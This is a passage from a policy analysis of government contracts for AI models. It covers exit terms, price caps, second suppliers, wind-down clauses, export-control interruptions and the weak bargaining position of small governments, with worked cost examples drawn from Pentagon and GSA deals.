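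Bowne concluded that AI firms find the Pentagon an attractive customer despite how it buys. They prefer negotiated contracts that are awarded promptly and can change as the work develops, and they are deterred by fixed requirements and by rules that don't exist in the commercial market. He therefore recommended that the Pentagon use other transaction agreements more widely and better train the officials who write them. He separately urged it to develop an ethical framework for AI with industry, universities and other countries.

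The Pentagon has since followed much of the procurement advice. Its 2025 agreements with the four developers were other transactions, and it signed the classified agreements of 2026 quickly. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms on permitted uses, and the Pentagon then excluded the company. This suggests that easier procurement mainly helps the government attract developers, and that keeping them also requires agreeing on how the model may be used. It doesn't refute Bowne, since he studied AI firms in general, and a small company that depends on its next award may worry much more about a slow contract than about a hypothetical use of its product.

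Bowne's theory of the "optimal buyer" draws on social exchange theory, in which people stay in a relationship while it offers them more than their alternatives do. Anthropic, with 300,000 business customers, had excellent alternatives. A start-up with one large customer is much less free to refuse.

### Exit terms for the buyer

An agency can secure most of its protection at signing, when the developer still wants the deal and the agency's staff are not yet used to its product. GSA's AI clause already gives agencies a right to export their data. An agency should make sure this covers saved prompts, conversation histories, records of the model's work and the examples used for any custom training. It should also set a deadline for delivery. The exported prompts will still need revising, because instructions that suit one model often produce worse results with another.

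An overlap period lets the agency keep the old service while it introduces the new one. The contract could give the agency the right to buy up to six more months at the existing price after either side ends the agreement. If the agency with the $1.2 million bill moved its work to the new service at an even pace, it would pay about $300,000 in extra fees during the overlap. The Pentagon's experience suggests that six months would be too short for a model built into a complicated platform.

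A cap on the renewal price prevents the developer from charging more because the agency is reluctant to switch, but it has to cover more than the token rate. FedScoop cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that agencies will find metered costs hard to predict because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Suppose the disability agency caps increases in its token rate at 10%. If the next model uses three times as many tokens per claim, the monthly bill can still rise from $8,000 to $26,400. A cap on the cost of summarising a standard set of claims would cover both the rate and the number of tokens.

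An agency can keep a second supplier in regular use at a modest extra cost. If the agency with the $1.2 million bill gave a fifth of its work to a rival that charged 10% more, it would pay an extra $24,000 a year. In return, it would have current test results for the rival's service, staff who know how to use it, and a believable threat to leave. The rival's share should include some difficult tasks, because drafting emails wouldn't show that it could take over benefit claims.

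Software can also make it easier to switch models. An agency can send all its requests through one interface, so that its other programs don't need rewriting when the model changes. GSA offers a version of this in USAi, where agencies can try models from several developers for a platform fee plus the cost of use. But an agency can also become dependent on the interface. The Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven but kept Maven, so Palantir was at least as hard to replace after the dispute as before it.

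### Exit terms for the developer

Under the standard American terms, a developer can leave early only if its contract allows it, so it needs to negotiate that right. Whether the government can accept it will depend on the length of notice. A developer that could leave on 30 days' notice would have strong leverage over an agency that needs six months to switch, so the agency would refuse the clause or pay less for the service.

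Equal notice periods can still favour one side. Anthropic is in the weaker position in its contract for computing power with the xAI division of SpaceX, a direct competitor. PitchBook (2026) reports that either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion. A developer whose supplier can leave on 90 days' notice takes a risk when it promises a government 180 days of continued service. Before relying on that promise, the government could ask where the developer would get computing power if the supplier left.

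A wind-down clause sets the terms for the period between notice of termination and the contract's last day. It should state who pays for engineers to help with the move, when the developer deletes the government's data, and whether the limits on use still apply. The limits matter most in a dispute like Anthropic's, because if they lapsed with the notice, a government could get unrestricted use for the rest of the period by announcing that it was leaving.

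Developers also need a way to withdraw individual models. An old model occupies chips that could serve newer ones, and it may have a flaw that the developer can't repair. Suppose it costs a developer $100,000 a month to keep an old model running for one agency. The contract could let the developer withdraw it after six months' notice, or keep it available for as long as the agency pays that monthly cost. A dangerous security flaw would justify much shorter notice, with a substitute model at no extra charge.

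The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic complicates any such right, because a government could treat a developer's power to interrupt service as a supply chain risk. A developer can reduce that danger by promising not to disable a deployed model during the notice period and by letting an outsider decide whether an emergency withdrawal is justified.

### A smaller government with few alternatives

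Most governments have far less to bargain with than the Pentagon or GSA. If a small country bought metered access for 20,000 officials at $10 a month each, it would spend $2.4 million a year, about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue at the February rate. It couldn't threaten the company's sales to defence contractors, and few other buyers would follow its example.

American states and cities can benefit from GSA's bargaining power because the new OpenAI and Anthropic discounts cover them too. According to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI's deal could reach roughly 23 million public workers. States can also collect their own evidence before committing. Business Today reports that Anthropic cites a four-week pilot with 34 software developers in ten Utah agencies, 71% of whom reported saving at least 20 hours. A state that ran the same pilot with a second model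 would learn how much it would lose by switching.

A foreign government also depends on decisions made in Washington. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be certain of complying, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum thinks such orders may push foreign customers towards models from their own countries. He said China has such models but Europe "has no real answer".

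A contract can divide the cost of an export order, though it can't stop the order. The government could ask the developer to stop charging fees on the day access ends, refund anything paid in advance, and help with the move to a model that the order doesn't cover. The government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers as a reserve. Suppose an interruption would cost the country $20 million and has a 5% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. A reserve that could do 60% of the work would prevent $600,000 of that loss, so it would be worth having if it cost $500,000 a year.

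Several small countries could buy together, or each could ask for any better terms the developer later gives a government of similar size. Agreeing to the second request costs the developer nothing at first, but it makes the developer more reluctant to grant concessions to anyone else. A small buyer's best chance is probably to ask for terms the developer already meets for a larger customer. Once Anthropic or OpenAI has a working system for exporting an American agency's data, offering the same system to a country with 20,000 officials costs very little.
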